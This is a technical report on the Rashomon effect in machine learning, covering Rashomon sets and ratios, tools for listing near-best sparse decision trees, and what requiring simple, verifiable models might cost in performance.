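# How often simple models perform nearly as well as complex ones, and what it costs to require AI systems that can be verified

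## The question, and the argument from many good models to verifiable ones

In statistics and machine learning, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that predict almost equally well on the same data. Some researchers hold that where the effect is strong, at least one of the near-best models is simple enough for a person to read. It also seems easier to prove things mathematically about a small model than about a large one. Together, these ideas suggest that a government or a company could require AI systems to have proven properties and lose almost no performance. Whether that is right depends heavily on the task and on what one wants to prove.

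### Models, training and policies

A model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan applicant's credit history, and returns an output, such as a prediction that the applicant will default. A model class is the set of all models of one form, such as all decision trees with at most ten leaves. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, and its leaves are the end points, each of which gives a prediction. Training searches a class for a model with a small loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. When there are only two possible answers, the simplest loss is the fraction of predictions that are wrong.

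A small loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, because a flexible model can overfit, meaning it fits chance patterns that don't recur. Developers guard against this by holding some examples back as a test set. The Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman described an example from the 1970s in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. Breiman trained a decision tree on 25,000 compounds of known structure and tested it on another 5,000. The tree, whose questions were chosen from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about spectra, was right 95% of the time both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. Below, "performance" means performance on data not used in training.

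Some systems make a sequence of decisions rather than a single prediction. For these systems, *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) defines a policy as a function from states of the environment to actions. For example, a policy could map a vehicle's position and fuel to its next move. (This report calls government rules "regulation".) Policies are harder to judge than predictions because, when chance affects the outcome, a good policy can fail on any single run and a bad one can succeed.

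### What formal verification adds to testing

Testing a system means running it on chosen inputs and looking at what comes out. Each test covers one input. Formal verification, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set it out, is a proof that covers every input in a stated region:

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

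Here $f$ is the model, $X$ is the set of admissible inputs, and $\psi$ is the specification, a precise statement of what the output must or must not be. Verification programs usually search for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output violates $\psi$. Finding one gives the developer a specific failure to fix, while proving that none exists shows that the specification holds for every input in $X$. The program can also run out of time before it does either.

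The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every one of finitely many inputs is itself a proof. A model with twenty yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a laptop can run through them all. A picture of 16 by 16 pixels in 256 shades of grey has $256^{256}$ possible versions, which is far too many to try.

Writing the specification is often the hard part of verification. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. It is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the neural network. It is easier to specify robustness, which requires that small changes to a picture not change its label, but a proof of robustness covers only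 robustness. A classifier that answered "dog" to every picture would be perfectly robust and trivial to verify, so a guarantee means little unless one also knows how well the system performs. For a policy, the specification normally covers the policy and its surroundings together (for example, that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below 0.1), so somebody must also supply a mathematical model of the surroundings.

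Proofs also take labour. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to greatly reduce the work of proving things about a given system, because a language model can write a proof and a small, separately verified checking program will reject it if it is invalid, however plausible it looks. The Rashomon effect bears on the separate question of how much performance a developer gives up by choosing a system whose properties can be proved.

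### Breiman's two ideas

Breiman's 2001 paper was a polemic. Most statisticians, he wrote, assumed a formula for how nature had produced their data and then estimated its coefficients. A small minority, including Breiman, treated that process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted. Two of the lessons he drew from the minority's work have remained influential.

Breiman named the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and in general many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest but differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman had also seen this effect in other kinds of models. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a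 quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions of about equal quality. He saw this mainly as a warning to colleagues who drew conclusions about how nature works from the coefficients of a single fitted equation.

Breiman called the supposed conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma", after Occam's razor. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own preferred method, in which a hundred or so trees vote on the answer, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The single tree made more errors than the forest on all ten data sets in his comparison, but the margin varied widely. The tree's error rate was 25.3% on diabetes records, against 24.2% for the forest, and 17.1% on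 handwritten postcode digits, against 6.2%. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

One of the published replies came from Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company. The company used scorecards, which assign points to each fact about a borrower and add up the points. He had found that every scorecard with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data, and that the one he kept slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. He did not claim this would happen on every data set.

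### Rudin's reversal

Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it the norm in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She argues that Breiman's two ideas are incompatible because, where many good models exist, some are likely to be simple, so the Rashomon effect "nullifies" the Occam dilemma.

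She came to this view through practical work. From 2007 her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using dispatchers' trouble tickets and records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The power company's engineers could also read the logistic model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. The theory, which came later, is roughly that noise in the outcomes enlarges the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, and that a large set tends to include simple models.

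Rudin also has an explanation for Breiman's B. She argues that he graded CART, a 1984 tree-building program he co-authored, and took the result as a grade for decision trees in general. CART chooses its questions by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, so it may miss a better tree of the same size. Later work supports her explanation. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that CART rarely produces one of the near-best trees, even after many attempts on different subsamples of the data.

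Rudin limits her claim to noisy tasks, where the same input can have different correct outcomes, and most of her examples are tables of records about people. She accepts that very complex neural networks do best on tasks without this noise, such as computer vision and language. A photograph that contains a chair, for example, always contains a chair. Her definition of "simple" is also broader than Breiman's. It includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including generalized additive models, which add up one readable curve for each input variable. Breiman's figures partly support her claim, with a narrow gap on diabetes and a wide one on digits. But on breast cancer records, which are also medical data, the forest cut the tree's error from 5.9% to 2.9%.

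### The argument in four premises

The case for cheap verifiability extends Rudin's reasoning by a step. It runs as follows.

1. For a typical prediction task, many different models come close to the smallest achievable loss.
2. Some of these near-best models are simple.
3. Both statements hold for the tasks where people want guarantees.
4. Simple models are verifiable: a computer can prove or refute the relevant specification with practical effort.

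It would follow that requiring verifiable systems reduces performance only slightly. "Slightly" here means that the loss of a simple model in the set of near-best models (the Rashomon set) exceeds the best loss by at most a tolerance, which the analyst chooses when defining the set.

Rudin and colleagues write, "Because there are many good functions, some of these functions are simple." This doesn't follow from the number of good functions alone, since a million near-best models could all be enormous. To fill the gap, Rudin and colleagues assume that every complex model in the class has a simple one close by, which can be true for one class and false for another. Nor is a large number of good models guaranteed. In *Why are there many equally good models?*, a survey of the causes of this abundance, Parikh (2026) notes that the set of near-best models tends to shrink when a complicated function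 produces the labels without noise, and that a real trade-off between accuracy and complexity then appears.

The argument depends most on its premise about which tasks matter. Data on credit, bail and hospital readmission are noisy and tabular, but much of the demand for guarantees concerns systems that process images, generate text or control actions. Rudin's theory excludes the first two. For control systems, Gross and colleagues found multiplicity among neural networks trained on the same demonstrations, which behaved identically in their environment but relied on different inputs. However, every policy they compared was a neural network, so the finding is not evidence that a simple policy would have done as well.

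Rudin and colleagues write that simple and interpretable models are "easier to verify", as well as easier to debug and use. They offer no theorem to support this, and the context suggests they mean a person checking a model by eye. The models a person can read may well overlap with the models a program can prove things about, but the argument only works if "simple" means the same thing in both cases. Their own recommendation for regulation is more modest. They want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, with exceptions where a model is 100% accurate, where no one needs a reason for its output, or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable one.

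### The cost of restriction

Let $P(f)$ be the performance of a model $f$ on new data. Write $\hat f$ for the best model available when developers may use anything, and $\hat f_R$ for the best available within a restricted class $R$. The cost of restriction is

$$C = P(\hat f) - P(\hat f_R).$$

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analysed this quantity for interpretability. They declined to define the word and simply treated the demand for it as an order to choose from a subset $R$ of a larger class $H$. Their basic results therefore apply to verifiability too. Let $E(f)$ be the probability that $f$ errs on a new input, so that $P = 1 - E$, and let $E^*(H)$ and $E^*(R)$ be the lowest error that any member of each class could reach. Then

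$$C = \underbrace{E^*(R) - E^*(H)}_{\text{what } R \text{ cannot express}} + \underbrace{\big[E(\hat f_R) - E^*(R)\big] - \big[E(\hat f) - E^*(H)\big]}_{\text{what the search misses in } R \text{, less what it misses in } H}$$

The part due to expression is never negative, because everything in $R$ is also in $H$. The part due to search can have either sign. A search can miss the best member of a class because it has too little data or too little computing time, and restricting the class affects these two problems in opposite ways.

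Restricting the class of models can help when data are scarce. The standard bound on the error from overfitting grows with $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how many different patterns the class can fit. Restricting the class never increases $d$. With a moderate number of examples, the reduction in overfitting may therefore match or outweigh the error added by fitting fewer patterns, so total error stays the same or falls. With plentiful data, the benefit of reduced overfitting fades, but the smaller class is still less expressive.

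Learning can take more computing time when the class of models is restricted. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow an example from learning theory, in which rules have the form "A or B or C" and each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. People can read such rules, but even when a perfect one exists, no fast general method can find a good one unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. The search can finish in reasonable time if the learner may rewrite the rule as one long list of three-way alternatives. For 20 yes-or-no inputs, this rewriting creates 64,000 new variables, needs more training examples and gives a result that few people would care to read. The readable class contains the perfect rule here, so the only difficulty is finding it. Rudin's complaint about CART is also about search. Better software can reduce this difficulty, but it can't recover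 accuracy lost because the class contains no good enough rule.

The measured loss in accuracy also depends on the comparator, the unrestricted model that stands in for $\hat f$. Rudin and colleagues give test accuracies for a FICO data set, where the task is to predict loan defaults from 23 facts about a borrower's credit. A modern program took 8.1 seconds to find a decision tree with seven leaves and an accuracy of about 72%. If regulation demanded a tree of that size, the measured loss would be the comparator's accuracy minus that 72%.

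| Comparator | Its accuracy | Cost of requiring the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | −2.3 points |
| Boosted trees (many small trees built in sequence) | 72.3% | +0.3 points |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | +1.8 points |

Measured against the random forest, the cost is negative, so the regulation appears to improve accuracy. This happens only because the forest was not the best model available. Of the three comparators, only the additive risk model fits the definition of $\hat f$, because it is the most accurate model that Rudin and colleagues list. It is also interpretable, so the cost would be zero if the regulation allowed models of that kind as well as small trees. The accuracies are uncertain by around two points, so even the signs in the table could be wrong. A researcher can find no cost because the unrestricted model was poor, or a large cost because nobody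 searched hard enough for a good simple one.

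## Rashomon sets: what they are, how large they are and how their members are found

Researchers can learn more from a list of every near-best model than from a search that returns only one, because the list shows the alternatives. Since 2022, programs have been able to produce such lists for small decision trees. Researchers define "near-best" in several ways, and the definition determines which models are listed.

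### The set, the tolerance and the ratio

Let $F$ be a model class and $\hat L(f)$ the average loss of a model $f$ on the training data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define the Rashomon set of $F$ as

$$\hat R(F,\theta)=\Big\{f\in F:\ \hat L(f)\le \min_{g\in F}\hat L(g)+\theta\Big\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that lies in the Rashomon set. For a finite class, it is the number of models in the set divided by the number in the class. For a class with continuous parameters, it is the corresponding ratio of volumes.

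A small example has 80 people, two yes-or-no inputs and an outcome that is positive or negative.

| First input | Second input | People | Positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 20 | 18 |
| yes | no | 20 | 9 |
| no | yes | 20 | 2 |
| no | no | 20 | 2 |

A rule that predicts the outcome from these inputs must give one answer for each group, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. The best one predicts a positive only when both inputs are yes. It makes 9 errors in the second group and 2 in each of the others, a total of 15 errors in 80. The rule "the first input is yes" makes 17, because it gets 11 people in the second group wrong. The two rules differ in loss by 2/80, or 0.025. At a tolerance of 0.03 they are the whole Rashomon set, and the ratio is 2/16. Every other rule makes at least 31 errors, so the set stays the same until the tolerance reaches 0.2, when three more rules join.

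Suppose instead that the four groups contain 20, 0, 0 and 0 positives. "Both inputs are yes" then makes no errors, and changing its answer for any group adds 20 errors. At a tolerance of 0.03, only this rule remains in the set, so the ratio falls to 1/16. The second rule was competitive in the first case only because outcomes in the second group split almost evenly, a small example of how noise enlarges the set.

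Some researchers express the tolerance as a fraction of the best loss instead of adding a fixed amount to it. With a 3% fractional tolerance, a rule in the first case could make at most 15.45 errors, and "the first input is yes" would drop out of the set. Most of the programs that list trees use fractional tolerances, while Semenova and colleagues add five percentage points in their experiments, so set sizes from the two lines of work aren't comparable.

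"Near-best" also means near the best model in $F$. If $F$ contains only trees with two leaves and the task is hard, the Rashomon set can be large even though every model in it is far worse than a neural network. The most relevant set for judging how much performance is lost by restricting the choice of models is the Rashomon set of a class broad enough to include the unrestricted model, but no program can list that set's members.

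### True sets, flat minima and distinct predictions

The definition above uses training data, so it gives the empirical Rashomon set. The true set replaces $\hat L$ with $L$, the expected loss on new data from the same source. Nobody can compute the true set, because $L$ is unknown. Suppose the real chance of a positive in each of the four groups equals the share in the table. Both rules then belong to the true set at a tolerance of 0.03. But if an analyst draws 20 new people from the second group, both rules are in the empirical set only when 9, 10 or 11 of them are positive, which happens about 45% of the time.

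More training data makes the two sets more alike. For a model fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, the probability that the training loss exceeds the true loss by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, the bound is 87% for 80 examples, which is too high to be useful, and falls below 1% at about 2,600. For a model that a program picked because it did well on those examples, the bound needs a further correction, which grows with the size of the model class.

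Measuring a Rashomon set by its volume in parameter space can give absurd results. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) mentions a linear score that uses both age in years and age in days. Leap years aside, raising the weight on years by 365 and lowering the weight on days by 1 changes no prediction. Infinitely many pairs of weights therefore describe the same model, and without a penalty on large weights the Rashomon set has infinite volume.

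Linear regression with squared error shows another problem. Let $X$ be the table of inputs, $\hat\omega$ the best weights, $C$ the strength of a penalty on large weights and $I$ the identity matrix. Semenova and colleagues show that the Rashomon set consists of all weights $\omega$ with

$$(\omega-\hat\omega)^\top (X^\top X + C I)(\omega-\hat\omega)\le\theta$$

This set is an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\omega$. The outcomes affect its centre but not its size. Replacing every outcome with a random number would leave the volume exactly the same, so the volume doesn't measure how predictable the outcomes are.

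Researchers also look in parameter space for flat minima, each a single connected region around one solution of a neural network where the loss stays low. A Rashomon set may consist of many separate regions, including narrow ones. It also exists for model classes such as decision trees on yes-or-no inputs, where there is no slope to measure.

To avoid counting one model many times, Semenova and colleagues define a pattern ratio, in which two models count as the same if they give the same prediction for every training example. The ratio is the number of distinct patterns of predictions that the Rashomon set produces, divided by the number that the whole class produces. In the 80-person example the pattern ratio is also 2/16. Counting trees would give a different result, because a tree for "both inputs are yes" can test either input first.

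The pattern ratio also has a weakness, because it depends only on the tolerance and the number of examples when a class can produce every possible pattern. For 80 people whose inputs all differ and a tolerance of 0.03, a near-best model can make at most two errors. The ratio is $(1+80+3160)/2^{80}$, or about $2.7\times10^{-21}$, whatever the outcomes are.

### Measured ratios and the Rashomon curve

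Semenova and colleagues estimated Rashomon ratios for 38 classification data sets from the University of California, Irvine's public repository (UCI). For each division of a data set into training and test examples, they sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth seven, with seven questions along each path. They labelled the leaves to fit the training data and checked which trees came within five percentage points of the best result from any of five standard algorithms. The ratios they call large are around $10^{-37}$% or $10^{-38}$%, and those they call small are $10^{-40}$% or less.

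These numbers look negligible mainly because of how the class is defined. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and the class includes all $2^{128}$ ways of labelling them, almost all of which are senseless. The ratio for a set of credit card records, $2.94\times10^{-37}$%, is exactly $1/2^{128}$, so practically every sampled tree qualified once its leaves had sensible labels. By the same calculation, about 75% qualified on voting records and 0.03% on banknotes. None qualified on the task of telling handwritten 4s from 9s. A Rashomon ratio means little by itself, but it is useful for ranking data sets when the class and the tolerance stay the same.

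The 2019 version of the work also measured how the ratio changed as the class grew. It used trees of depth one to seven on the 38 classification data sets and polynomials of degree one to eight on 14 regression data sets, for which the plots show the volume of the set instead of the ratio. On all 52 data sets, as the class grew, training error first fell while the ratio changed little, and then the error levelled off while the ratio dropped steeply. With error on the horizontal axis and the ratio on the vertical axis, the points form a Γ shape, which Semenova and colleagues call the Rashomon curve. The number of near-best trees still increases with depth, but more slowly than the total number of trees in the class.

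The corner of the Γ marks the smallest class of models that gets close to the lowest training error. The corner was at a tree depth of four for the Monks-1 data set, three for Skin Segmentation and one for Nursery-2. Models from the corner did at least as well on new data as models from larger classes. A regulation that capped trees at the corner's depth or deeper would therefore not have reduced accuracy on new data.

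The score of 52 out of 52 is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes data sets that showed only one arm of the Γ. Part of the pattern is also guaranteed, since enlarging a class can never raise its lowest training error. Semenova and colleagues point out that an analyst can find the corner without computing any ratio, by shrinking the class until the training error jumps. The classification curves stop at trees of depth seven, so a forest or a neural network might still do better even where a curve is flat.

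### When different algorithms perform alike

Estimating the Rashomon ratio takes a lot of sampling, so Semenova and colleagues suggest running several different algorithms instead. If the algorithms all perform about equally well on held-out data, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

The evidence comes from the same 38 data sets. The five algorithms were logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines with smooth, curved class boundaries. Wherever the ratio was large, the algorithms' accuracies were within about five percentage points of one another, and each algorithm's test accuracy was within about five points of its training accuracy.

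That evidence shows how algorithms perform when the Rashomon set is large, but an analyst wants to infer a large set from similar performance across algorithms, and this inference sometimes fails. On the banknotes and on the handwritten 4s and 9s, all five algorithms did well although the measured ratio was tiny. Algorithms can also perform similarly because the inputs hardly predict the outcome, which makes every model equally poor. Another possibility is that the algorithms found nearly the same model, which the 2019 version recommends checking by counting the examples on which their predictions differ.

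The five-percentage-point threshold is also coarse. On the FICO loan data, the most accurate model listed by Rudin and colleagues beat a seven-leaf tree by only 1.8 points, which this test would count as similar accuracy. General-purpose algorithms may also perform similarly because none of them suits the task. Semenova and colleagues give the example of image recognition, where convolutional neural networks, a specialised design, outperform many general-purpose methods.

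The inference is often unnecessary. If logistic regression is among the methods that match the boosted trees, the analyst already has a fairly simple near-best model. Finding out whether an even smaller one exists requires a search.

### Why the search is hard

Finding the best small model is generally NP-hard. This means that a method that was fast in every case would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. Hyafil and Rivest proved a result of this kind for decision trees in 1976.

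Finding the smallest decision tree that makes no errors on its training data is NP-hard, because a method for doing so could also solve the standard NP-hard problem of choosing the fewest fire stations that put every district of a city within reach. In the tree version of this problem, each district is a positive training example, and each possible site is a yes-or-no input that records whether the site reaches the district. There is also one negative example, for which every input is no. An error-free tree must separate this example from all the districts, so each district must have a yes for at least one input tested on the negative example's path. The sites tested on that path therefore reach every district. Conversely, any set of sites that reaches every district gives an error-free tree that tests them one after another. So the smallest error-free tree tests the fewest sites that reach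 every district.

The result concerns the worst case, and the difficulty grows mainly with the tree's depth and the number of inputs. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that recent programs can typically find the best tree of limited size for a real data set in seconds.

CART and other older programs avoid the problem by being greedy, which means that they take the question that looks best at each step and never reconsider. Optimising programs instead minimise a score for the whole tree,

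$$\text{share of training examples predicted wrongly}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf. In the 80-person example, "both inputs are yes" needs three leaves and "the first input is yes" needs two. The third leaf removes two errors, or 0.025 of the loss, so the larger tree wins at $\lambda=0.02$ and the smaller one at $\lambda=0.03$. Trees with few leaves are called sparse.

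Greedy choices fail badly when inputs matter only in combination. Suppose the outcome is positive when exactly one of two inputs is yes, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither input alone helps predict the outcome, so a greedy program may choose irrelevant inputs that happen to correlate with the outcome in the sample. On real data the loss of accuracy is usually moderate. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which optimised trees were 1–2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to 10 points on some data sets. Many of the differences in accuracy that people attribute to interpretability are no larger than these gaps.

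### Listing every near-best tree

Finding all the near-best trees is harder than finding one. A tree is either a leaf or a question with two smaller trees below it, and there is no point in repeating a question on the same path. With $k$ yes-or-no inputs, the number of trees of depth at most $d$ is therefore

$$N(d,k)=1+k\,N(d-1,k-1)^2,\qquad N(0,k)=1$$

before anyone labels the leaves. For 20 inputs and depth four this comes to about $8.4\times10^{18}$, too many to check one by one.

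*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list a complete Rashomon set of sparse trees. The program first finds the best score and multiplies it by one plus the tolerance to get a threshold. It then grows partial trees and computes the lowest score that any completion of each could reach, counting only unavoidable errors. Some errors, such as the 15 in the 80-person example, are unavoidable because people with identical inputs have different outcomes. If the lowest possible score exceeds the threshold, the program discards the partial tree and everything that could grow from it. It saves memory by grouping subtrees with equal scores.

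On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ near-best trees in 46 seconds, while a random sampling method found 488 distinct trees in the same time. On COMPAS, a set of records about criminal reoffending, a tolerance of 15% and a small penalty per leaf gave $10^{12}$ trees. Before TreeFARMS, researchers could not tell how little of the set their samples covered.

Later programs were designed to save time and memory. SORTD, by Arslan and colleagues, produces the trees in order from best to worst, so a user who stops early still has the best ones. SPLIT, by Babbar and colleagues, builds on the observation that greedy choices do most harm near the root of a tree and little near the leaves. It searches all combinations of the first few questions, assumes greedy choices below them, and then optimises the lower parts separately. On bicycle rental records, it took about 10 seconds,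 compared with about 1,000 for a full optimiser. RESPLIT extends the idea to whole Rashomon sets, but its results are approximate. In the original tests, 370 of its 380 trees for the bicycle data belonged to the true set, but only 243 of 460 did for a data set on HIV. Nearly all the rest missed the cutoff by less than 0.01.

The fastest of these programs is PRAXIS, which Heile, McTavish and colleagues presented in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026). For each possible question, it uses a quick method to build one tree for each of the two branches and adds up their scores. If the total exceeds the threshold, it drops the question. Otherwise it searches both branches in the same way. Each branch can use whatever part of the threshold the other leaves, so its allowance grows when the program finds a better subtree for the other branch. Heile and colleagues compared the programs on trees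 of depth five, with a 3% tolerance and $\lambda = 0.02$. A dash means that a program exceeded 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Data set | Examples | Yes/no inputs | TreeFARMS | SORTD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s | 0.1 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 min | 11 min | 49 s | 0.8 s |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | – | 18 h | 39 min | 26 s |
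| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h | 43 min | 35 s |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | – | – | 37 h | 50 min |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | – | 40 min |

Every tree that PRAXIS returns lies within the threshold, but it can miss some that qualify because the quick method may overestimate a branch's score. On 22 data sets where an exact program could list every qualifying tree, PRAXIS recovered at least 98% of them on average. RESPLIT did much worse on large problems. On the Churn data, none of its trees belonged to the Rashomon set, and PRAXIS found more than a million trees better than RESPLIT's best.

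PRAXIS also finds single trees quickly. With a 3% tolerance, its best tree matched the proven optimum on all of the data sets (up to 50) where both it and an exact optimiser finished. On a set of news articles, PRAXIS took less than three minutes, while the optimiser took more than 20 hours. So when trees of about this size perform much worse than complex models, failure to find the best tree in training is no longer a good explanation. Faster search doesn't change what the trees can express. It also doesn't affect overfitting, because all these programs rank trees by their training score.

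The lists have other limits. PRAXIS takes time in proportion to the number of trees in the set, so it doesn't make a set of $10^{12}$ trees practical to list. The programs accept only yes-or-no inputs, so someone must first turn a number such as income into questions like "is it above $40,000?". A list is complete only for the cut-off points chosen. Most of the tests used trees with a depth of five, although PRAXIS also handled depth seven in 11 seconds on data where SORTD did not finish within 150 hours.

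Once a list is finished, a program can easily check each tree on it for a further requirement, such as fairness or the use of particular inputs. If TreeFARMS or SORTD has completed its list and no tree on it meets the requirement, then no such tree exists for that depth, set of questions and tolerance. A list from PRAXIS can't prove this, because one of the missing trees might qualify.

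## Why a large set of good models should contain a simple one

Programs such as TreeFARMS list the near-best members of a class that is already simple. To show that requiring verifiable models sacrifices little performance, one must show that the Rashomon set of a broad, complex class contains a member of a simple one, which is harder. Semenova and colleagues give two arguments that a large Rashomon set will contain such a model. In one, the simple class is a random sample of the complex class, and in the other, it is a network of points that comes close to every good complex model.

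### Simple models as random draws

Suppose that a complex class has 100,000 models and that 1,000 of them are near-best on new data, a Rashomon ratio of 1%. Before looking at any data, someone draws $s$ of the models at random and treats them as the simple class. Each draw misses the Rashomon set with a probability of about 99%. For a ratio $r$,

$$P(\text{at least one draw hits the set})\ \ge\ 1-(1-r)^s$$

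Semenova and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 of the 100,000 models are near-best, 526 draws suffice for a guarantee that holds with 99% probability. If only 100 are near-best, it takes 5,156 draws. The 99% also allows for the chance of an unlucky set of training data. The chance of drawing at least one near-best model is about 99.5% in both cases, and in the first case about 460 draws would bring it to 99%.

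A hit is useful because it limits how badly the best simple model can do. Let $L^*$ be the lowest expected loss in the complex class, $\gamma$ the tolerance, $n$ the number of training examples and $|S|$ the number of simple models, with losses between 0 and 1. If at least one simple model has an expected loss of at most $L^*+\gamma$, then with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ the lowest training loss in the simple class, $\hat L_S$, satisfies

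$$L^*-\sqrt{\frac{\ln|S|+\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2n}}\ \le\ \hat L_S\ \le\ L^*+\gamma+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

The upper limit holds because a model with a low expected loss rarely has a much higher training loss, and the simple model with the lowest training loss has one at least as low. The lower limit guards against overfitting. A small class is unlikely to contain any model whose training loss is far below its expected loss. For 526 models, 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the two square roots are 0.025 and 0.016. The chosen simple model's loss on new data then exceeds $L^*$ by at most the tolerance plus about four percentage points. Searching all 100,000 models would raise the first square root only to 0.030, so in this example the smaller class protects only slightly better against overfitting.

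The theorem assumes that the simple class is a random draw from the complex one, which real simple classes are not. Semenova and colleagues call this assumption "artificial" but defend it as a rough picture of a simple class spread evenly through a complex one. In this theorem, "simple" means only that the class has few members, so a random selection of 526 neural networks with a billion weights each would qualify.

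Models that are simple in the ordinary sense share a form, so they tend to fall inside or outside the Rashomon set together. In the 80-person example, the set contained two of the 16 possible rules, "both inputs are yes" and "the first input is yes". Six rules drawn at random from the 16 would include at least one of these two with a probability of 62.5%. If the simple class is the six rules that use at most one input, it includes "the first input is yes".

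Suppose we swap the outcomes of two groups, so that the people with two noes have 9 positives and those with a yes only on the first input have 2. The best rule still makes 15 errors and the runner-up 17. The Rashomon ratio is still 2/16, and six random draws would still include a good rule with a probability of 62.5%. But the runner-up is now "the two inputs agree", and every rule that uses at most one input makes at least 31 errors. Whether a simple good rule exists therefore depends on which rules are good, and the Rashomon ratio measures only how many there are.

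Treating simple models as random draws can also greatly underestimate the chance that one of them is good. At the ratio of $1/2^{128}$ for the credit card records, a 99% chance of a hit would take about $1.6\times10^{39}$ draws, which is more models than any class people would call simple contains. But an ordinary training program easily finds a near-best tree for those records, because it gives the leaves sensible labels.

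### Simple models as close neighbours

The covering argument doesn't rely on chance. It needs a distance between models, such as the largest difference between their outputs on any input, and it makes two assumptions. One is that the loss changes smoothly: if two models are within $\delta$ of each other, their losses on any example differ by at most $K\delta$, for some constant $K$. Squared error has this property when outputs and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. For two outputs $a$ and $b$ and an outcome $y$,

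$$|(a-y)^2-(b-y)^2|=|a-b|\cdot|a+b-2y|\le 2|a-b|$$

so $K=2$. The other assumption is that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance $\delta$.

Let $f$ be a near-best complex model, $g$ its simple neighbour and $\ell$ the loss on one example. Averaging over the training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ gives

$$\hat L(g)=\hat L(f)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell(g,z_i)-\ell(f,z_i)\big]\ \le\ \hat L(f)+K\delta$$

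With squared error and $\delta=0.01$, replacing the complex model with its neighbour raises the loss by at most 0.02.

The size of the Rashomon set sets a minimum on the number of such neighbours. If we pick as many near-best complex models as possible while keeping any two more than $2\delta$ apart, no two can share a simple neighbour, because two models within $\delta$ of the same point are at most $2\delta$ from each other. There are therefore at least as many simple neighbours as models picked, and a more spread-out Rashomon set has room for more. Semenova and colleagues conclude that the Rashomon set contains at least this many simple models.

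That conclusion is slightly too strong. The complex model $f$ may already have a loss $\theta$ above the lowest, and its simple neighbour's loss could then be as much as $\theta+K\delta$ above the lowest. Suppose an event happens in 55% of cases and each model is a single number, the forecast probability. The simple models are the multiples of 0.1, so $\delta=0.05$. A forecast $c$ has a squared error $(c-0.55)^2$ above the minimum, so at a tolerance of 0.017 the near-best forecasts run from 0.42 to 0.68. The forecasts 0.42, 0.53 and 0.64 are more than 0.1 apart, so the theorem implies that the set contains at least three simple models, but it contains only two, 0.5 and 0.6. The neighbour of 0.42 is 0.4, which lies just outside. The theorem becomes correct if the complex models come from the smaller Rashomon set with tolerance $\theta-K\delta$, because their neighbours then stay within $\theta$.

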